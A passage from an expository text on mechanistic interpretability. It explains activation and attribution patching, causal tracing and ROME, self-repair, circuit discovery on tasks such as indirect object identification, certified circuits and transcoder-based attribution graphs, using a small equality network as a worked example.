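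Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the exact relation between the two tests. The drop in output from corrupting a component equals the rise from restoring it plus an interaction term:

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, component restored) − Y(clean, component corrupted) + Y(corrupted)

For h₃, this term is 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.02 + 0 = −0.02. It measures how much a component's effect depends on the activations in the rest of the network. It is zero when the later layers just add the two contributions.

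In real models, the two tests can differ enough to rank components in a different order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used both tests to rank attention heads on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it differed more from the original. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15.

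Corrupting one attention head at a time and restoring one at a time rank the heads differently, and neither ranking is the correct one. Corrupting gives low scores to backup heads, because they take over only when other heads fail. Restoring gives scores near zero to heads that detect a repeated name, because they help only when other heads are also in their clean state.

### Replacement values without a second prompt

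Researchers often want to remove, or ablate, a component rather than compare two prompts. They can replace its activation with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on a randomly chosen input (resampling). The choice can change the result. Each unit in the equality network's first hidden layer is 1 for four of the sixteen inputs, so its mean is 0.25. The table shows how each replacement affects the network's answer for the input (1, 1, 0, 1).

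| Replacement | h₁ or h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | no change | no change | flips |
| Mean (0.25) | flips | no change | no change |
| Resampled | flips ¼ of the time | no change | flips ¾ of the time |

Zero ablation cannot detect that h₁ matters, since h₁ is already 0. Mean ablation misses h₄, because setting it to 0.25 still leaves y slightly above 0. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between chosen prompts because it controls what changes and tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

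### Direct and indirect effects

An activation can affect the output directly or by changing later activations. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates these routes. Let Y be the output, Z the activation that changes from z to z′, and M all the other variables that respond to Z, which change from m to m′.

total effect = Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m)

direct effect = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)

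indirect effect = Y(z, m′) − Y(z, m)

An ordinary patch measures a component's total effect on the output. Measuring only the direct effect also requires holding everything else at its original value. In a transformer, an attention head at the last position has a direct effect through the residual stream, while a head at an earlier position can affect the output only through later attention heads.

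In the equality network, h₄ has no direct connection to y, so its whole effect on y is indirect. Its effects through g₂ and g₄ nearly cancel, and patching h₄ measures only the net effect. Measuring the effect through each route separately requires path patching, which changes one connection at a time.

Papers on tracing facts use "indirect effect" in another sense. They treat the change in the prompt as the cause and measure how much of its effect on the output passes through a given activation.

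### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposes estimating all the effects at once from gradients.

Let f(a) be the metric as a function of one activation a, with everything else as in the corrupted run. If f is close to a straight line between the corrupted and clean values, then

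f(a clean) − f(a corrupted) ≈ (a clean − a corrupted) × ∂f/∂a

where the gradient is the one at the corrupted value. If a is a vector, one multiplies entry by entry and adds up the products. The formula is gradient times input from the previous section, applied to an internal activation with the corrupted run as the baseline. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so Nanda estimates a speedup of 30,000 times in the GPT-2 XL example.

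The estimate is poor when the function is far from linear between the two values. In the equality network, restoring h₁ in the run on (1, 0, 0, 1) raises y from 0 to 0.01. But the sum before the last ReLU is −1.98 in the corrupted run, so y is flat there, the gradient is 0, and attribution patching estimates that h₁ has no effect. In the clean run, the gradient for h₁ is −1.99, so the estimate is that setting h₁ to 1 will lower y by 1.99, when y can fall by only 0.01.

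Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. Nanda recommends using it to find candidates and then patching those properly. Patching exposes a false alarm in one extra run, but a component that the approximation misses may never be patched.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the method's error to curvature in the layers after the patched component. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the leading error is ½δᵀHδ. They compute this term with one more backward pass and flag an estimate as unreliable if the term is large compared with the estimate. Correcting only for the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function increased the error to above 750%. For large changes, they split the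 patch into several small steps. Using five steps cut the error on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by up to 82%.

The analysis assumes that the network is a smooth function, as most current transformers are. It would not help with the equality network, where the second derivatives are 0 wherever they exist, so the estimate of −1.99 would wrongly appear perfectly reliable.

### Tracing facts through a language model

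The best-known use of patching is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). They then restored internal states from the clean run and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

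Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs around this site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. States just before the answer also had strong effects, as expected, but the site in the middle layers was a discovery.

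Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up properties of the subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention heads in later layers copy those properties to the end of the prompt. This explanation of the results goes beyond the causal evidence because it describes an algorithm, a lookup followed by a copy.

To test it, they built an editing method called ROME. It treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory that returns a value vector when multiplied by a key vector. ROME finds a key k for the subject and a value v that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. It then edits W so that Wk = v, changing the other stored key-value pairs as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

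Zhang and Nanda found that the middle-layer peak depends heavily on the noise. With 145 pairs of facts, they replaced the subject with another real one, for example the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, and the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. The peak under noise was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. In GPT-2 small, for example, noise made a head that normally helps with the IOI task appear to hurt performance. They don't conclude that the results with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than noise did.

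### Finding a fact and editing it

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing the fact there should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, the paper compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at that layer.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held on tasks where success varied more. Hase and colleagues used four editing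 methods to erase facts, strengthen them, and force the right answer from a noisy prompt, and tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

They interpret tracing as finding where information about a fact passes through the model on a given prompt, and editing as finding where a change can override it. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute.

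*Weight Patching* (2026) argues that an important activation in a module does not show that the module's own weights implement the capability, since the activation may combine results computed earlier in the network. It therefore intervenes on weights instead of activations.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location. In one example, they found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps the behaviour at the edited location, which also weakens ROME's support for the lookup hypothesis.

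Tracing effects sometimes predict which layers can be edited successfully. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, including LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits kept working beyond the layers with strong tracing effects. These correlations compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact, so the two results are compatible.

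### Self-repair

Removing a component can have little effect because later components compensate. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, also reduced it less. These responses were strongest for the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

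This model developed its backups without dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and that some researchers had suspected of causing such backups. They must therefore have another cause.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in several model families and found self-repair on ordinary text. They measured it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

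Possibly 30% of the repair comes from normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before the final matrix. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. This part of the repair doesn't require any later component to respond to the removal.

Self-repair resembles the problem of backup causes in philosophy. A head may produce the answer in a normal run even though the model would have given much the same answer without it. The head's direct effect measures its actual contribution, while its total effect measures how much the model depends on it.

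### Whether an effect carries over

If patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5, it may not have the same effect when something else in the model changes too. In the equality network, raising h₄ from 0 to 1 increases y by 0.01 when the other hidden units are 0, but lowers it by 0.01 when h₂ is 1. The effect of replacing several activations together may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small hurt performance on the IOI task less than replacing 26 of the most relevant ones.

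Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time generally can't detect such interactions, because it never produces the combinations of activations where they appear. The paper proposes changing an earlier head and then remeasuring the later head's effect.

Kadu and colleagues tried this on two kinds of attention head in GPT-2 small: Name Movers, which copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. Changing an S-Inhibition head altered the effect of a Name Mover's output by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. In this case, a single measurement of the effect remained a good estimate after the S-Inhibition head changed. The experiment held the Name Mover's output fixed,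 so it did not measure how the S-Inhibition head shapes that output. They call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

### What an activation represents

Meng and colleagues' results are often read as showing where a model represents a fact. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that causal tracing identifies what an activation represents almost entirely by its use, meaning its effects on later outputs. An activation counts as representing "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" because of its effects on outputs such as "Paris". The test does not measure the activation's information, meaning its correlation with the earlier states that produced it.

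In the equality network, the information an activation carries does not determine whether restoring it changes the answer. Among inputs of 0s and 1s, h₄ is 1 exactly when x₃ is 0 and x₄ is 1, whichever corrupted input one chooses. But restoring h₄ changes the answer when the corrupted input is (1, 1, 0, 0) and not when it is (1, 0, 0, 1). Geiger and colleagues adopt a stricter standard, under which an activation must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property.

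Chalmers also doubts that tracing finds anything as general as a belief. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" but still fail to name the tower when the prompt begins "Rome has a tower called". Tracing also requires the researcher to choose each fact in advance, and in its present form does not extend to goals or probabilities.

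## Circuits: tracing paths through the network

Patching one component at a time shows which components matter, but not how they connect. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that suffices for a given behaviour, such as completing one kind of sentence.

Researchers look for circuits in a language model by treating it as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream, so even a small model has thousands of edges.

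### Path patching

Path patching changes one connection at a time, so it can separate the nearly cancelling effects of h₄ in the equality network. Suppose the clean input is (1, 1, 0, 1), where h₄ is 1, and the corrupted input is (1, 1, 0, 0), where h₄ is 0. The table shows what happens when each connection in turn carries the corrupted value.

| Patched connection | g₁, g₂, g₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
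| none | 0, 1, 1 | 0.01 | different |
| h₄ → g₁ | 0, 1, 1 | 0.01 | different |
| h₄ → g₂ | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | same |
| h₄ → g₄ | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | different |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | same |

Ordinary patching gives only the last row. Before the final ReLU, the change through g₂ lowers the sum by 1, and the change through g₄ raises it by 0.99.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a formal way to express claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

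### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task. One example is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

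For each sentence, the researchers made a corrupted version with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They then worked backwards from the output, patching only the direct path from each attention head to the logits and bypassing all other heads. Three heads in the late layers strongly pushed the output toward the right name, and two others pushed it away from that name.

Wang and colleagues looked at where the three supporting heads attend and what their weights compute. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit. When the researchers applied a head's weights directly to a name, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues concluded that these heads, the Name Movers of the previous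 section, copy whichever name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Attention weights depend on how well a query vector at the current position matches a key vector at each earlier position. They therefore patched the paths from earlier heads to the Name Movers' queries, and found four S-Inhibition heads that steer attention away from "John". In earlier layers, they found heads that detect that "John" is repeated.

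The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Its three main classes correspond to the steps of a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

Path patching showed that certain heads affect the output through certain others. The proposed algorithm, in which one head copies names and another marks repetitions, came from studying each head separately. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, points out that path patching on its own only identifies important heads.

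The result is close to an algorithmic account, but it has gaps. The rule gives no answer when both names occur twice. It also doesn't account for two heads that make the right name less likely. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads might help the model hedge against large errors. They did not analyse the MLP layers, although the model fails at the task when every MLP layer after the first is removed. Some heads in the circuit are backups that copy the name only when the usual Name Movers are missing, which is a case of self-repair.

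### Pruning and scoring edges automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. An algorithm called ACDC starts with the whole graph and tests one edge at a time by replacing the edge's value with its value from the corrupted run. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

The equality network has 24 edges. With the same clean and corrupted inputs as above, and with a rule to cut any edge that the answer can do without, only three remain:

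x₄ → h₄ → g₂ → y

If ACDC must also preserve the value of y, it keeps h₄ → g₄ and g₄ → y. The network compares both pairs, but neither circuit includes anything from the first pair because patching misses whatever is the same in both inputs.

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects at once, by applying attribution patching to edges. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

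score(u → v) = (z corrupted − z clean) · ∂M/∂v

where z is the output of u, M is the metric, and the gradient is with respect to the input of v. In the equality network, h₄ → g₂ scores −1 and h₄ → g₄ scores 0.99. The second score is exact. The first is far too large, because y starts at 0.01 and cannot fall below 0.

EAP-IG uses the same remedy as integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. In the previous section's example, restoring h₁ in the run on (1, 0, 0, 1) raises y from 0 to 0.01, but attribution patching estimates no effect. Averaging over the whole route between the two values gives exactly 0.01, but using only a few points can give a poor estimate. The gradient is zero except on the last 0.5% of this route, so five evenly spaced points ending at the clean value would give an estimate of about 0.4.

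Most automatic methods also combine an edge's scores across all token positions, which can hide an important edge when a large positive effect at one position cancels a large negative effect at another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Preventing cancellation between positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when using a different subset of the data. On another task, a version of EAP that scores each position separately found circuits that were about as faithful but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

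### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

Researchers usually judge a circuit by three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** the model still performs the task when the circuit runs normally and replacement values fill the rest of the network.
- **Necessity:** the model fails when replacement values fill the circuit and the rest runs normally.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing it could do without. A simpler measure is the share of the model's edges that it contains.

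Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was complete, meaning that it included everything the model uses for the task. Their 26-head circuit did much better than a simpler one but failed the hardest of these tests.

As with patching, the result depends on the replacement values. The three-edge circuit in the equality network is sufficient if the other edges carry their values from the run on (1, 1, 0, 0), since y is then 1 and the answer is "different". But if they carry their averages over all sixteen inputs, h₄ falls to 0.5, g₂ falls to 0.25, and the sum before the last ReLU is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.99 = −0.49. The answer becomes "same", so the circuit is no longer sufficient.

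Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a similar disagreement in language models. Their software, CircuitKIT, measures sufficiency in two ways, both on a scale where 0 is the corrupted model's performance and 1 is the full model's. Patching recovery fills everything outside the circuit with values from the corrupted run, while ablation sufficiency fills it with zeros or averages. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for two tasks in six models, and chose zeros for the ablation test.

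Patching recovery was at least 0.91 in all twelve cases. Ablation sufficiency ranged from 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on the IOI task. The high patching scores are less impressive than they seem because these circuits discard only the lowest-scoring 30% of components. Yet zeroing that 30% was enough to ruin some circuits' performance.

In another experiment, they looked for the circuit that makes a small chat model refuse harmful requests. The circuit they found recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour under patching, but when they set everything outside it to zero, the model was more likely to comply than refuse. The patching score would have badly misled anyone who planned to strip the model down to this circuit.

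Sufficiency doesn't identify a unique set of components either. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, a method called contextual decomposition found a circuit that scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation. Yet none of the fifteen heads that Seth and colleagues took as the standard IOI circuit were among its top fifteen components, twelve of which were MLP layers. (Wang and colleagues had left these layers out of their analysis.)

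### Many circuits for one computation

Cutting edges one at a time can produce different circuits for the same computation, depending on the order in which the edges are tested. In the earlier example of a gas grill with two igniters, an algorithm that starts with the first igniter will cut it, because the flame stays lit without it, and must then keep the second. If the algorithm starts with the second igniter, it will keep the first.

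In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this happens in language models. They used a copying task in which a model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and must predict the target. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. The task is the same in all five conditions.

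They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used three fresh samples of words for each condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was only 0.37 between circuits from different frequency bands and 0.39 between circuits from the same band, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency.

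But the small difference between bands was statistically reliable in every model. Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four bigger models. From structure alone, one might conclude that the models use partly different mechanisms to copy rare and common words.

Further tests found no reliable evidence of this. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one condition to the edges common to all five, accuracy on the other conditions improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that condition. The edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all models above 70 million parameters.

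They also copied activations at the last position from a run on one band into a run on another, and checked whether the model then gave the first run's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both runs used the same band.

The edges common to every condition contained almost all of the standard copying mechanism, in which some heads record which token came before each position and others use that record to apply the rule from the first section for continuing A B A B A. The circuits differ mainly in the edges around this mechanism, so different traced circuits can perform the same computation.

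A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remained for a circuit's own band. Replacing missing values with zeros eliminated this advantage, but it also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, where a small advantage would be hard to see.

To check whether these tests can detect a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table it had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, and removing MLP layers did the reverse.

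In those six, the same procedure found clearly different circuits for the two rules. Average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. Mechanisms that compete inside an ordinary language model might be harder to tell apart.

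The main result also held on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, where edges specific to one band helped the other bands at least 94% as much as they helped their own band. But all the language models come from one family, and ACDC made a single decision about each edge for all token positions, so the study could have missed differences between positions. Finding out whether the models contain several independent pathways, as the grill with two igniters does, would require removing several of the circuits together.

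Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a common way of testing circuits hides how much they vary. Many researchers keep every outgoing edge of each component in a circuit when they test it, including edges that the search rejected. With this method, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99, depending on the model. Accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 when only the selected edges were kept.

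### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

If a circuit explains how a model performs a task, the same parts should recur across examples of the task, and removing the circuit should hurt that task more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested for both in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions.

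A task's circuit consisted of the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples of the task. The units were attention heads and whole MLP layers in one analysis and individual MLP neurons in another. The scores came from two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total credit from layer to layer.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
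|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples, but removing one task's circuit damaged other tasks about as much as its own. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred across examples. There were exceptions, such as the neuron circuit for IOI, whose removal did not affect accuracy on that task.

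The larger circuits were not specific to their tasks because they shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

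These results weaken the common argument that if two tasks use the same components, the model solves them with the same algorithm. Earlier researchers had found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign that the model solves both in the same way. Li and Subramani object that the model may need the shared components for almost any task. Removing those components and testing the model on unrelated tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

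A component shared by several circuits can also do different things in each. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that the same Name Mover head can carry different internal signals for different sentence templates.

Li and Subramani built circuits in Gemma-2-2B from features, units chosen for their meaning. Features are directions in activation space that a separate training procedure finds. The circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

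### Certified circuits

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the parts that survive changes to the data. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a voting procedure that works with any search method. The procedure deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. If it is absent from more than that share, the procedure certifies that it is outside the circuit. Otherwise the procedure abstains and leaves the edge out.

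The votes support a mathematical guarantee. Changing an example can affect only the runs that keep it. If someone changes r examples, a run omits all of them with probability pʳ, so an edge's share of the votes can shift by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge with a share above τ therefore keeps its majority whenever

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 for image classifiers. With these settings, this holds for one change but not for two. Covering five changes at the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset. Because the procedure estimates the shares from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

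Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. The certified circuit for IOI matched the ordinary circuit's perfect accuracy with 58% fewer edges. On a harder version of the task, with test prompts unlike those used in the search, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Reusing computations between runs kept the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

The guarantee covers changes to the examples while the model and the search method stay the same. The certified circuit may not be the only one that would work. If a search always tests the first of the grill's two igniters before the second, it will cut the first in every run, and the certified circuit will contain only the second.

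## Attribution graphs built from learned features

A circuit made of attention heads and MLP layers shows where in a network a computation happens, but researchers still have to work out what each part contributes. Attribution graphs instead use features, which are learned directions in activation space that people can often label, for example as "Texas" or "say a capital". For one prompt, an attribution graph shows which features influenced which others and which influenced the output.

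### From neurons to features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they don't work well as the parts of an attribution graph. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

A layer with two neurons can represent three concepts by giving them the activation vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present at a time, the two activations together identify it, but neither neuron stands for a single concept.

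A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f, then rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c

Training minimises the difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty that keeps most features at 0 on any one input. In the example, three features recover the concepts exactly when the rows of E and the columns of D are the three directions and b and c are 0. In a language model, people label a feature by looking at the texts where it is most active.

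An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. Tracing one feature's effect on a later one is difficult when an MLP layer lies between them, because the effect depends on the state of many neurons. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP layer. It has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

### A replacement for the MLP layers

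Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out Anthropic's method for building attribution graphs. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature gets its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, aₖ is the list of feature activations at that layer, and ŷₗ is the estimate of the MLP output at layer l. JumpReLU outputs 0 for inputs up to a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged.

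The largest transcoder trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs simpler by letting each feature contribute to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1. But the original model may work through such a chain, in which case the simpler graph misdescribes it.

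Substituting the transcoder for every MLP layer gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.) Errors in early layers build up in later ones, so Ameisen and colleagues construct a closer approximation for each prompt they study, called a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and then adjust the replacement in three ways:

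1. They fix each head's attention weights at their values in the original run.
2. They fix the numbers by which normalisation divides the residual stream.
3. They add back the difference between each true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, as a constant called an error node.

The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

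### Edges, pruning and grouping

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the rate at which the target's input changes with it. This is gradient times input again, applied between features. Because the adjustments make everything between two features linear, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its value before JumpReLU.

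If we treat the hidden units of the equality network as features, its graph for the input (1, 1, 0, 1) has five edges:

| Edge | Weight |
|---|---|
| x₄ → h₄ | 1 |
| h₄ → g₂ | 1 |
| h₄ → g₄ | 1 |
| g₂ → y | 1 |
| g₄ → y | −0.99 |

The last two add up to the output, 0.01.

A language model's graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of every length, is

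B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. Influence is computed from absolute values, which hides cancellation. In the equality network, g₂ has 50.3% of the direct influence on y and g₄ has 49.7%, though one raises y and the other lowers it.

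A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features that play the same role into "supernodes" by hand. One reason features share a role is that some properties take more than one feature to represent. For example, no single feature that gets its input directly from x₃ and x₄ can represent "the second pair is unequal". Before thresholding, such a feature is a weighted sum of x₃ and x₄ plus a constant, so its values on (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same total as its values on (0, 0) and (1, 1). If it is active on both unequal pairs, it must also be active on at least one of the equal pairs. The network therefore needs both h₃ and h₄ for this property, and only a supernode that combines them corresponds to a variable in the rule.

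### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

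In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model takes both steps, but also found a shortcut operating alongside them.

The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers tested the graph by intervening on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model give completions that were not capitals.

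They then traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it looks up the capital of whichever state the middle features represent. Swapping in places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

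In such a test, Ameisen and colleagues hold MLP outputs at precomputed values throughout the layers where they intervene, to avoid counting a feature's effect twice, and they also keep attention weights fixed. A direct effect such as that of "Dallas" on "Texas" is then almost certain to appear, so the informative results are the later effects and the change in the answer.

The interventions are also strong. Setting a feature to 0 often isn't enough to change the answer, so researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the methods paper's case studies, they typically also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. A successful test is therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

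### How far to trust a graph

In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature, one at a time, in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features in the original model. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted.

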